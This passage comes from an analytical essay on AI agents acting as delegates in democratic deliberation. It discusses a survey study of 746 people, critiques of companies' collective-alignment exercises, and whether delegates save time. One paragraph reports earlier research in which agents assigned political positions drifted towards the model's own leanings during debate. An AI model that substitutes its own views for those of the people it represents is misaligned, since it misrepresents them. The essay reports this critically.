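These effects are small, but if they simply add together, someone who asks for 100-word messages, as little cooperation as possible and exact numbers gets a match about 9 points better than someone who asks for five-word messages, full cooperation and no numbers. Having a delegate at all improved the match by only 6.2 points on average, compared with the budgets of groups in which the character had no delegate, so knowing how to instruct a delegate could matter more than having one.

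Organisers could deal with some of this by limiting message length and rotating the speaking order. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because someone whose job is at stake may have good reason not to compromise. If everyone learned to demand stubbornness from their delegates, nobody would gain an advantage and the group might struggle to agree on anything.

#### The study with people

The researchers then recruited US adults through an online survey site, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results, and analysed answers from 746 people. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, a delegate interviewed the person and took their place. In the third, a single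 AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget on its own.

Most people preferred to speak for themselves. On a scale of 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, delegates 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness.

If people gave the single AI 50 points out of 100 and direct discussion 60, delegates would recover 68% of the gap by scoring 56.8, a gain of 6.8 points. If the scores were 20 and 80, delegates would recover the same 68% by scoring 60.8, a gain of 40.8 points. The percentage therefore means little without the size of the gap. The table gives the actual gaps in standardised units, which compare the difference in average ratings with how much ratings usually vary.

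| Measure | Delegates above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% is the highest of the three satisfaction figures, and most of the gaps are fairly small by psychology's usual standards. The fairness result is more favorable to delegates, because the remaining difference between them and direct discussion was too small to distinguish from chance.

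Some participants were dissatisfied, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People whose agents were less cooperative liked delegation more, relative to speaking for themselves. This is a problem for designers, because an agent that pleases the person it represents may make the group's discussion worse. Most participants (80%) were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

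The study can't show how delegates compare with a citizens' panel, because even in the "direct" discussion the other four members were AI agents. Participants split about evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, but none of them had taken part in a human discussion in the study. The researchers also fixed the budget and its four options in advance, and no real decision depended on the result. People may be much less tolerant of a timid delegate when it is negotiating something that matters to them, such as their redundancy pay.

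The study also cannot show whether delegates reach better decisions. Landemore's case for including more people depends on those people thinking differently from one another, and delegates that run on one model may share its blind spots however varied the people they represent. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as a debate went on. In the discussions about teams of AI agents, 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some actions, while only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem. The invented characters may have caused this lack of variety, but it would also be expected if the delegates thought alike.

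### Input without control

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that such input doesn't give the public control, because a company that invites input has already decided where it is welcome. They acknowledge that these exercises have led to some improvements, but they expect the public's interests to conflict with investors' at many points, such as over where a company gets its training data. They think that investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will set the agenda, whatever legal structure the company has.

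The exercises so far fit this description. OpenAI says it is less likely to change the more fundamental rules in its Model Spec in response to public input. Anthropic's constitution ranks the company's instructions above those of its customers. Abiri points out that the constitution doesn't necessarily apply to models the company supplies to the US military, so even a constitution written entirely by the public might not give it a say over those models.

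Meanwhile, companies and officials have made much larger decisions in private. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September 2026. It lets the companies meet regularly to set safety standards, which they had feared competition law might prohibit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating a body to coordinate safety tests before they release models. They say they modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, but a federal agency oversees that organisation and none would oversee the AI companies' version. None of the three companies has asked a representative group of people whether this arrangement is acceptable.

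The best reply to Lazar and Pascal is that giving participants control could have made some decisions worse. In OpenAI's exercise, for example, people judged requests for tailored political content one at a time. Helping one candidate write a leaflet for young farmers seems to do little harm. The danger comes when campaigns make millions of such requests, each aimed at a particular voter's weaknesses. If the result had been binding, about a thousand unelected people would have loosened a rule that affects elections around the world, without having considered the main risk.

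That is a good argument against a binding survey, but a much weaker one against binding deliberation. OpenAI knew about the risk and could have told the participants. The participants might then have reached the same conclusion as the company, and if they hadn't, their reasons would have been worth hearing. The example shows that people need the relevant information before they decide, but it doesn't settle who should have the final word.

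A company could also give up some of its control. It could promise in advance to adopt any proposal that passed a certain threshold, or else publish its reasons for rejecting the proposal and let an independent panel decide. It could let participants choose some of the questions, much as Anthropic let its participants write their own statements. But a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, unless a law or contract prevents this.

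Lazar and Pascal want democratic oversight of AI companies and a publicly funded AI developer that works only in the public interest. They estimate that this would take about ten times the commitment behind the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Frazier proposes a panel of a hundred Americans whose choices would determine which models the federal government buys. The panel would cost less and still put some pressure on companies.

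### Could delegates save enough time?

If general AI is close, the main attraction of AI delegates is speed. Organisers could run thousands of discussions at once, at any hour, without a venue. But discussion is only part of the time the process takes. If delegates had finished Engaged California's discussions in a day and analysts had taken a fortnight over the report, legislators could have read it before their final votes. Starting earlier with human participants would have achieved the same thing, and faster discussions wouldn't have made officials act on the findings any sooner.

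Saving a few months could still matter under a very short timeline. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that general AI will arrive within the next year, with each month equally likely. A process that takes 12 months then has a 50% chance of finishing before general AI arrives, and one that takes eight months has a 67% chance. If a late result is worthless and the two processes cost the same, the faster one is better if its result is more than three-quarters as valuable as the slower one's.

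*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that deliberation is inherently slow because people need time to understand each other and change their minds. It proposes using AI to translate, summarise and moderate while people do the discussing themselves. This would save less time than using AI delegates, but it might save quite a lot of money for a panel like the EU's, with 24 languages.

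The DeepMind study offers some contrary evidence. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after a direct discussion and by 13.9 points after a delegate had spoken for them, so delegation seems to have preserved most of the change. But no group filled in the budget twice without a discussion or delegation in between, so some of the change may have occurred only because people don't give exactly the same numbers each time. The figures also don't show whether people understood the subject better.

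AI delegates would save the most time where the company that runs the discussion also makes the decision. A company could recruit a few thousand people in advance, interview them about what risks they would accept, and have their delegates discuss each new model before its release. Anthis and colleagues suggest that delegates could also consider information that companies can't readily share with the public. California's SB 1159 prohibits AI from replacing a real person at a city's public meeting, but it wouldn't obviously stop a company from using delegates.

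Nobody has tested delegates on secret information. The arrangement would require a lot of trust because the company would supply both the delegates and the evidence, and the people represented couldn't check what either had left out. An independent body could run the delegates instead, perhaps on several companies' models so that they didn't all share the same blind spots. That body would still need the company's permission to see the test results, unless a law required the company to disclose them.
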